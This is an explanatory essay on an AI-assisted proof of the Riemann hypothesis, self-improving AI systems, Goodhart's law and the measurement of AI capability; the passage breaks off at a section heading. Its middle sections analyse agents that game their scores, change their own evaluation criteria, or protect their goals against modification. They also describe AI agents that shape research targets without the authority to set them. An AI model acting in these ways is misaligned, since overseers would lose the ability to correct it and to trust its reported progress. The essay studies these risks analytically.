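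Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He compares the approach to Deep Blue's search through chess positions. The Riemann hypothesis, like chess, may not have required much intelligence, but establishing that would mean studying the proof closely, which is very hard to do.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how far the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is too high by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating how many primes lie below a number never grows much faster than that number's square root, which for a trillion is a million.

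On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that the proof also covers the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He didn't publish a written proof. He first said the draft was over 250,000 pages, but according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted this was a joke. The draft was actually about 60,000 pages.

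Cutts (2026) explains in *AI is turning math into a science* that nobody needs to read the code to find out whether the proof is correct. A fairly simple program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. People still have to check that the kernel works and that the Lean version of the statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Within a day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library had confirmed the proof. Other mathematicians ran it independently, and Yates reports that they used several checking programs in case one had a fault.

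Cutts estimates that reading the code at the speed of ordinary prose, eight hours a day, would take a person more than 3,500 days, even without stopping to think about it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on computer-checked proofs, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Some mathematicians and philosophers don't think the code is a proof in the full sense. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have a special status because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can work through the whole argument alone. For that to be possible, a proof has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas.

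The point about trust is the weaker part of this argument. Anyone with enough computing power can run the Lean code without taking Alpöge's or Claude's word for the result. They still have to trust the software and the computer, but mathematicians already trust a great deal that they haven't checked. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that mathematicians have to rely on one another for methods outside their own expertise, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

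The point about understanding is much stronger, because someone who runs the code learns only that the hypothesis is true. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said he would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. Cutts quotes him as saying, "I just don't care that that exists." Ellenberg thinks the purpose of a proof is to produce understanding. He said this a year before the announcement, so whether or not he is right, he didn't change the standard after a machine had met it.

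The code still matters. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin with the words "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". A correct proof removed that condition from all of them at once, whether or not anyone understood the proof.

People also disagreed about what a proof is long before language models existed. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that people must be able to survey a proof, meaning recognize it and reproduce it as the same proof. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could realistically check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that their proof challenged common assumptions about the kind of knowledge a proof provides.

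Yehuda Rav, whom Enayat also discusses, emphasised what a proof contains besides its conclusion, such as methods, constructions, and connections to other problems. He imagined a machine that could decide any mathematical statement, to ask what mathematicians would lose if they had only its answers. The Riemann code gives them more than that machine would, because it contains every step of an argument. If the steps include useful methods, people may be able to extract them.

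The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), accuses AI companies of promoting "a new value system" in which technical validity matters more than understanding. The announcement did put validity first, but the ideal of a completely formal proof is much older than these companies, and De Toffoli and Duede say many people already regard it as the gold standard. Mathematicians could hold this ideal without giving up understanding, because until recently they could hardly ever get a valid proof of an important theorem unless somebody understood it.

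### Digesting a proof

Tao (2026) described this problem in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* three months before the announcement. Mathematicians want to solve problems, develop theories, train students and understand the world. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on all of them. Tao expects AI to pursue one goal so hard that this is no longer true.

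Tao breaks problem solving into five stages. Somebody finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and later work it into the standard theory of the field, often with a better proof than the original. If AI speeds up the early stages much more than the later ones, correct proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. Tao would therefore give more credit for explaining and checking proofs and less for being first, and he considers a formally verified proof incomplete if nobody can explain it.

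"Incomplete" is a more useful description than "not a proof", because it leaves room for further work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what happened in the ten days after the announcement. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, which would take around 60 working days to read at Cutts's speed, instead of 13 years. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had three AI systems write a 265-page explanation. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude and stated which steps it still took on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to related problems, although its result still depends on three published theorems. Axiom's extension suggests that the proof does contain the kind of methods Rav had in mind.

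A proof that people can read may still be wrong. Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on the Riemann hypothesis without AI, released a 940-page manuscript on the same day as Alpöge. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument relied on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians could read the manuscript, but it failed to prove the theorem, which had been proved in code that nobody could read.

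Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, had already objected to the idea that people could concentrate on digesting proofs, because AI can do that too. When an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, Tao published a digestion of it and disclosed that the ideas in the digestion came from AI. Weinreich compares this to a beginner who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and who may win a game without having chosen any of the moves. He also argues that people come to really understand an argument by writing it themselves, so reading a machine's explanation isn't an adequate substitute.

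AI wrote most of the explanations of the Riemann proof, which supports the first part of this objection but doesn't settle the second. Students learn a great deal of mathematics from textbooks other people wrote. Who wrote them matters little, as long as the students can answer questions about the argument, find its weak points and use it on another problem. Tao's own test is that authors should be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result. A mere messenger would probably fail it.

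The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has so far kept both standards: correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said it still required "rigorous human understanding". Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided about the prize.

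In this dispute, people rather than AI are deciding what "proof" should mean. Claude produced something that met one of their standards but not the other, and they now have to choose between the two or name them separately, as Black did with heat and temperature. The same could happen to "intelligence" if AI systems keep showing combinations of abilities that people don't have.

The proof could still lead to a discovery. Alpöge thinks its real lesson is that mathematicians lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign of a bad setup. If an AI system found a new concept that reduced the proof to thirty pages, mathematicians could check the shorter proof and try the concept on other problems. They would then have good reasons to adopt it without trusting the system.

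## How a self-improving system's measure of improvement shapes it

Mathematicians who dislike a new standard of proof can ignore it. A self-improving system can't ignore its own standard, because the standard determines which changes to the system last. This standard is its criterion, the score or test by which one version counts as better than another. In its simplest form, self-improvement is a loop:

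1. Copy the current version and change something, such as its code, its training or its instructions.
2. Score the changed copy on the criterion.
3. Replace the current version with the copy if the copy's score is higher. Otherwise discard the copy.
4. Start again.

If $s_t$ is the version after $t$ rounds, $s'$ is the changed copy, and $C$ is the criterion, then

$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s' & \text{if } C(s') > C(s_t) \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

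The formula contains nothing about the system except its score. If the criterion includes only programming tests, the loop keeps a change that makes the system better at programming and worse at explaining its programs. An ability outside the criterion may still improve if it depends on the same things as the abilities inside it, but nothing prevents it from declining. Similarly, some fish populations have lost their eyes over many generations in dark caves because good eyesight is no advantage there.

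Many gains in performance don't involve this loop. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, counts a gain as self-improvement only if the AI has changed itself and the change lasts. A model often gives better answers when it has more time to think, but the extra time doesn't change the model for later questions. An AI that finds a better way to route delivery vans has improved the vans' software, not itself.

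### Proving that a change is an improvement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most demanding version of the loop in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its software and what its designers know about its surroundings. It also has a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a value. The proof searcher works through pairs of proofs and programs until it proves that switching to the new program would raise utility.

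The proof has to establish more than that the new program is better than the old one. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the condition is

$$U(\text{switch now}) > U(\text{keep searching})$$

Here $U$ is the machine's expected utility. The right-hand side includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine will not accept a small improvement if it would do better by waiting for a large one. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. The machine could delete its proof searcher if it first proved that doing so would give it higher expected utility than keeping it.

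"Optimal" means optimal according to the utility function, which the machine doesn't choose. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, Schmidhuber describes this function as "arbitrary" and "user-defined". A user could specify finding cures or writing very long poems, and the machine would optimize for either equally rigorously. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* adapts the design to language models, where the utility function also comes from outside, as data that the system can read but not edit.

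A Gödel machine is impractical because hardly any useful change to an AI system can be proved to be an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that writes software. A tool for running tests might help the agent, but a tool designed for one set-up can confuse an agent that works in another, so the only way to find out is to try it.

### Testing changes instead

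Zhang and colleagues built a system that does this. It consists of coding agents, each made up of a language model and a program that supplies the model's tools and instructions. The agents edit the program while the model stays the same.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads records of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Zhang and colleagues keep these weaker agents because a change that doesn't help at once may make a later one possible.

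After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long texts, and a form of peer review. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes or when each agent could build only on the latest version.

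People set the criterion in this system, and the agents can't alter the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for picking parents. The agents are judged on programming tasks, and editing an agent is itself a programming task, so a better programmer should be better at making the next improvement. If the agents were judged on their poetry instead, the system might produce better poets that were no better at editing their own code.

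Researchers can also get different agents from the same benchmark by scoring it differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of the tasks and its best descendant solves 42%, while agent B solves 35% and has a descendant that solves 55%. Although A scores higher than B, a system designed for long-term progress should build on B because B has produced the better descendant.

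### Editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions about what to change. The procedure is meant for programming, so someone has to rewrite it before the system can work on anything else. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system edit this procedure too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself.

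They tried the system on two tasks outside programming. In one, it read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During self-improvement the robot had to walk, but for the final test the agents had to write a reward for raising its body as high as possible. These are the median scores over five runs:

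| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the original meta agent throughout | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement, because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Hyperagents did not beat the hand-adapted system by a statistically significant margin, but they beat the version with the original meta agent, so changing the improvement procedure helped. Most of the successful robots jumped, which raises the body higher than standing up straight.

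Some of what the meta agents learned was useful elsewhere. They had given themselves a lasting memory and a record of how each version performed. When Zhang and colleagues set them to improve agents that grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems, those graders improved substantially within 50 rounds, whereas the original meta agent had produced almost no improvement.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a progression from machines that require proof that a change is an improvement, to machines that test their changes, to machines that edit how they improve themselves. The measure of improvement has changed much less than the rest of the design. Hyperagents can't change their tasks, their scoring or the language model they use, and in the main experiments they also couldn't change how the system picks the parents of new agents. Zhang and colleagues have begun to let hyperagents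 edit the rule for picking parents, and they accept that a fully self-referential system would also be able to change how it is evaluated.

A system can compare two editing tools by their effects on the score, but it needs a third rule to judge between two scoring rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that the fewer limits people place on what an open-ended system can change, the harder it is to make sure that it keeps improving and doesn't degenerate.

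Other systems from 2026 go further in what they change, but not in who sets the criterion for improvement. Huxiu reports that a system called ELITE raised its score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 60.0% to 85.6% without altering its language model. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters edited them directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it hadn't seen, but smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. In results that Huxiu cites under the name RSI Tax, checking the changes accounted for 75% to 94% of the cost.

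### Models that grade themselves

Developers can also have the model write several answers to a question, grade them, and train on the ones with the best grades. This is attractive when no program can check the answers, and it can work if the model is better at recognizing a good answer than at writing one. But the grades depend on the same knowledge and mistakes as the answers.

One simple method takes the most common answer as the right one. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question nine times, independently each time. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 27% of the time. Training on the majority answer therefore makes the model more reliable on questions it mostly got right and more consistently wrong on those it mostly got wrong. Its answers agree more often in both cases, so a developer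 who measured improvement by that agreement would see steady progress even on questions where the model was getting worse.

A model can set its own tasks without grading itself. AlphaZero played chess against itself, but the rules of the game determined who won. A language model can invent programming exercises and have a computer run its solutions to check them. It learns little from exercises it always or never solves, so it can aim for those it sometimes solves.

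However, difficulty alone is a poor guide to what is worth learning, because endless puzzles are moderately difficult but pointless. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues mention a partial solution, which is to use language models as stand-ins for people's sense of what is interesting. The system then chooses its own tasks, but by a standard learned from human writing, so pretraining still influences the criterion after people stop choosing the tasks.

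### Who sets the targets in AI research

AI companies run a slower version of the loop with people in it. They change how they build a model, measure the result, keep what helps, and use the finished model to help develop the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor without help, but says "we are not there yet".

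AI already writes much of the code at some companies that develop it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude produces it. Huxiu reports that AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google, but that only 11.9% of proposed changes involve very little human interaction.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a person in the company's research organization worked. OpenAI had also reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to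 eight hours. In OpenAI's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

It is harder to say how much faster research has become. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October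 2026* (2026).

If progress really has doubled, the people doing the research must have become more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities depend on both methods and training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. To double overall progress without speeding up the growth of compute, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour, $L$, and compute for experiments, $E$. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

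$$\sqrt{L \times E}$$

With $E$ unchanged, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra thinks the figure may now be closer to ten, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12. Both numbers depend on either METR's uncertain estimate or people's impressions of their own productivity, and on an assumption about the relative importance of labour and compute that could easily be wrong.

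AI does less well when it has to run a whole research project. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they hadn't seen. Their best attempt achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, after an adjustment for running more slowly. The comparison is demanding because people seldom publish the many ideas that don't work. Both models also have successors now. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but it had probably memorized parts of the paper, so its score is weak evidence that it could have invented the method.

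People still set the targets. OpenAI says its researchers set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to expand, pause or release a system. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes the field similarly, although AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That is weaker evidence of human control than it may seem, because a short decision about what to train can matter more than a large amount of code.

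AISI also notes that the more of the work each generation of AI does, the more it shapes the next one. An agent that suggests which experiments to run, or summarizes the results for a busy researcher, can influence the targets without the authority to set them.

### When success changes the weights

A criterion can change without anyone deciding to change it. Developers make faster progress on abilities that a computer can check, and they may then give those abilities more weight because of that progress.

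Suppose a system has two abilities, both starting at 50. A computer can check one of them, and the other requires slow human judgement. In each round, the checkable ability gains 20 points times its weight, and the other gains 10 points times its weight. The weights start equal. After each round, the developers reset them to each ability's share of the total. If $a$ is the checkable ability, $b$ the other and $w$ the weight of $a$, then

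$$a_{t+1} = a_t + 20\,w_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t + 10\,(1 - w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = \frac{a_{t+1}}{a_{t+1} + b_{t+1}}$$

| Round | Checkable ability | Other ability | New weight of the checkable ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 52% |
| 2 | 70.4 | 59.8 | 54% |
| 3 | 81.3 | 64.4 | 56% |
| 4 | 92.4 | 68.8 | 57% |
| 5 | 103.9 | 73.1 | 59% |

The system now scores 91.2 under the latest weights and 88.5 under the original ones. The abilities are the same in both calculations, so 2.7 points of the reported score come from re-weighting.

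The re-weighting also changed the system. With equal weights throughout, the abilities would have reached 100 and 75, for a score of 87.5. Re-weighting raised the final score by a point even when measured with the original equal weights, because the developers moved effort to where it had more effect. But the ability that needs human judgement ended up about two points lower. If the developers kept re-weighting, the weight of the checkable ability would approach 100%.

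This depends entirely on the rule for resetting the weights. If the developers instead gave each ability the other's share as its weight, to help the weaker one catch up, the abilities would reach 96.9 and 76.6. Real developers have no such formula, but their budgets, customers and published benchmarks may have a similar effect. They can guard against this effect by continuing to calculate the score with the original weights.

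### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated now, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Part of the law is simple statistics. Suppose each version of a system has a true quality $q$ and a score $m = q + e$, where $e$ is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or tricks that work only on those particular tasks. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and follow bell curves, and we measure everything from the average, the expected quality of a version with score $m$ is

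$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; m$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of $q$ and $e$. If they are equal, a version that scores ten points above the average is only five points better on average. Selection has raised the quality and the irrelevant part of the score by the same amount.

The effect can be large even when no version is better than the others. If ten versions each have a 50% chance of solving any task, and each attempts 100 tasks, the highest scorer will typically get about 58%. A loop that kept this version would record an eight-point improvement even though the system had not improved.

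Zhang and colleagues' two systems give an idea of how much this matters in practice. Both used a small set of Polyglot tasks to select agents, then tested the best ones on the whole benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 points on the small set but only 16.5 on the full one. Hyperagents gained 20 points on the small set and 18.3 on the full one. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to tasks that had played no part in the selection.

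Testing a system on new tasks of the same kind can't show whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Hyperagents agreed with 71% of the conferences' decisions on papers outside the training set, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean they can write good reviews. A conference may reject a good paper because a reviewer misunderstood it, and a system that learned to predict the misunderstanding would score higher. Systems also sometimes find ways to raise a score without doing the task better, so people have to check how the systems got their results.

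Goodhart's law barely applies when the measure is the goal itself, as winning at Go was for AlphaZero's developers. Tests of intelligence, by contrast, use a few tasks to estimate how a system would do on many others. A criterion for intelligence is therefore especially likely to become less accurate as systems get better at meeting it.

### Why an agent might protect its criterion

So far, people have set the measure of improvement or let it drift. The redefinition claim is that a system that controlled its own improvement might choose a new aim. The main objection is that a rational agent would have no reason to do so.

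Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents will try to keep their goals unchanged. An agent chooses actions based on how well the results would serve its current goals. If it changed those goals, its future self would work towards something else and its current goals would probably go unmet, so the change would look like a mistake by its current standard. Bostrom's 2014 book includes goal preservation among the few aims that would be useful for almost any final goal, so an agent trying to cure cancer and one trying to make paperclips would both have reason to pursue it.

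Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a formal model of an agent that changes itself only if the change would strictly increase the value it expects, according to its current utility function. The agent already takes the best actions by that function, so acting on a different one could at most give an equally good result. It therefore never changes its utility function or how heavily it discounts future rewards. Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, which may replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the present one.

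Tom Everitt and colleagues examined when the argument works in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They consider agents that can change either the rule by which they choose actions or their utility function. Suppose an agent has the utility function $u_0$ now and will have $u_k$ after $k$ more steps, and $h_k$ is everything that has happened by then. The agent could evaluate its future in two ways:

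$$V_{\text{current}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, u_0(h_k)\Big], \qquad V_{\text{future}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, u_k(h_k)\Big]$$

The factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later results less weight. Suppose an agent values correct proofs and expects to write ten. It could change its utility function to value every page of text equally, after which it would write a thousand pages and no proofs. The agent refuses this change if it judges by its current function, because the total would fall from ten to zero. If it judges by the function it would have after the change, it accepts, because the total would rise from ten to a thousand.

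Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what its modifications will do and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. An agent that fails to anticipate them may change its goals by accident, because it doesn't distinguish actions that alter its code from actions that don't.

The result also depends on conditions that are easier to meet in theory than in practice. The agent must plan perfectly, its modifications must affect the world only through its later actions, and it must not care which utility function it has for its own sake. Bostrom describes a case in which these conditions fail. If other agents could inspect an agent's goals and would cooperate only with a trustworthy partner, the agent might serve its present goals better by adopting more trustworthy ones.

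### Measures that serve a goal

An agent might change how it measures improvement even if its goals never changed, just as someone who wants to be healthy may switch from counting calories to measuring blood pressure. A system with a fixed goal, such as curing diseases, would need a way to measure whether a new version was better at it. If it found that its old tests of intelligence predicted success poorly, that goal would give it a reason to replace them.

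In the earlier example with two abilities, an agent that valued both equally would let the weights follow the results, because it would then reach 88.5 by its own standard instead of 87.5. An agent that cared three times as much about the ability that needs human judgement would keep the weights equal, because letting them follow the results would give it 80.8 by its own standard instead of 81.3. Both agents would be protecting their goals, although only the first would change the criterion to do so.

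The argument for goal preservation therefore applies fully only to what an agent values for its own sake. Intelligence is usually a means to something else, for both a machine and its developers, so a system could redefine it without changing its final goals. The new definition would serve those goals but might be useless to anyone who didn't share them.

### Agents without settled goals

The formal results also assume that the agent has a single utility function to protect. Nobody has written one into a current language model. Its behaviour comes from pretraining, learning from results and the instructions it receives, and it may pursue different aims in different conversations. If two of its tendencies conflict, there may be no fact about which one is its real goal. The model could still resist changes to some of its tendencies, but these results don't predict which ones.

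It is also unclear what would count as the self-improving agent. The system that improves from year to year at an AI company is an organization of people, programs and models. A model that helps design its successor is a separate model, and it can't pass on its goals by leaving a line of code unedited, because developers produce much of the successor's behaviour through new training.

Small errors in passing on a goal could add up. If each generation kept 98% of the weight that the previous one gave to the original goal, no single step would look like a change of goal, but after 35 generations the original goal would have less than half its weight. Each generation would judge the next by a standard that had already moved slightly. A system that kept a copy of the original criterion could detect this drift, and would have a reason to correct it if it still gave the original goal enough weight.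 The argument for goal preservation is therefore more persuasive for a system that can specify and check its successor's goals than for one that depends on training.

### When the concepts behind a goal change

An agent could keep the exact wording of its goal but lose track of what the goal means. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world, or ontology. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, the new model may not include those things. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan towards its goal again.

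The goal of increasing general intelligence could lead to such a crisis. Suppose an agent's model of the world includes a single quantity, general intelligence, because the abilities of all the systems it has seen rise and fall together. It later learns that there are three separate abilities with no common cause, and that they rose together only because earlier developers improved all of them at once. Two possible successors now have these scores:

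| Successor | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Y | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The agent could take "general intelligence" to mean the average score, in which case X is better, or the lowest score, in which case Y is. Both interpretations match the old concept for every earlier system, so the agent can't use the old concept to choose between them. Wanting to preserve its goal doesn't help either, because both preserve it equally well.

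De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for such cases. An obvious start is to match the old model's judgements wherever they were clear, but both translations do that here. To choose between them, the agent would need to know why anyone wanted general intelligence. If its developers wanted a system that could take over any job without failing badly, Y would be the better choice, and if they wanted new discoveries, X probably would be. An agent with only the old score and no record of their reasons would have to ask them or make a new choice of its own.

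## How capability can be measured beyond the human range

An AI system choosing between two possible successors needs scores that can still distinguish them when both outperform every person. Most existing scores can't do this, because they compare systems with people or with answers that people wrote.

### Where human scales run out

Google DeepMind's researchers plan to score AI systems on each cognitive ability by the percentage of adults they outperform. If the sample had 1,000 people, a system that beat all of them would score 100%, and so would a far better one. IQ has the same problem. About one person in a billion would have an IQ of 190 or more, and about one in nine trillion would have 210 or more. Far fewer than nine trillion people have ever lived, so an IQ of 210 doesn't correspond to a rank in any real population. METR rates AI agents by how long people take to do the tasks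 the agents can complete, so its scale can't cover tasks that people can't do at all.

Scores on a benchmark with fixed questions can't exceed 100%, and they become unreliable before that because the people who write the answers make mistakes. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 40 of them. A system that gets everything right will score 96%. A system that scores 98% must have reproduced at least 20 of the mistakes, so near the ceiling a higher score can mean a less accurate system. Experts can correct the key if they can follow a system's reasoning where its answers differ from the key, but otherwise they can't tell which is wrong.

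High scores can also be fragile. Kearns points out that seemingly meaningless changes, such as a paraphrase or new names in an arithmetic problem, can greatly change a model's score.

### Head-to-head ratings

Chess needs no answer key, because the rules determine who wins. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system that turns results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, and a draw counts as half a win, A's expected score in a game is

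$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points raises that to 91%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The scale has no upper limit, and it works even when all the players are machines.

Large gaps on this scale are mostly extrapolated. When AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none, the score showed only that the gap was big. To estimate its size, testers need opponents of intermediate strength. If each of ten new versions scores 76% against the one before, the last is 2,000 points above the original, which implies odds of 100,000 to 1. Hardly anyone would play enough games to check those odds, and they could be wrong, because a version may beat its predecessor by exploiting a weakness that other opponents don't have.

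A game can also be too easy. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so neither can gain rating points on the other, however much their other abilities differ.

In a hard enough game, Elo ratings register abilities that people lack, provided those abilities win games. Language models mostly don't play games with clear winners. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. If one answer is better in a way voters can't recognise, that won't affect their votes. A model can also gain votes by flattering people or sounding confident. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting of results for commercial models has distorted the site's comparisons.

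### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Every benchmark is too easy for some models and too hard for others. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. An easy benchmark and a very hard one can share a scale because models of intermediate ability connect them. The zero point and unit size are conventions, and Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150.

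| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, which gives the previous record as 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later.

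The best score rose by about 9 points in the seven months to March 2026 and by about 15 in the next eight. The distances between scores depend on the formula, so the larger rise may not mean that capability grew faster. When $\alpha_b$ is 1, an improvement from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does one from 88% to 95%. Nobody has shown that these are equal gains in capability. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances, though the order of the models would be much the same. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking Fable 5.2 above GPT-5.4 Pro than for measuring the gap between them.

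The index can rise as high as its benchmarks allow, without reference to people, but it can register an unfamiliar ability only if somebody writes a benchmark that requires it. If a model learned to fit shapes together in seven dimensions, its score would not reflect this skill today. If Epoch AI added a test of the skill, the model's high score on it would fit badly with its other results, because the formula represents each model's capability with a single number.

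Developers can raise the index by training for the kinds of task it includes. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on this kind of work. If so, part of the acceleration on the other measures is improvement at the specific kinds of task developers trained for.

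### Prediction loss

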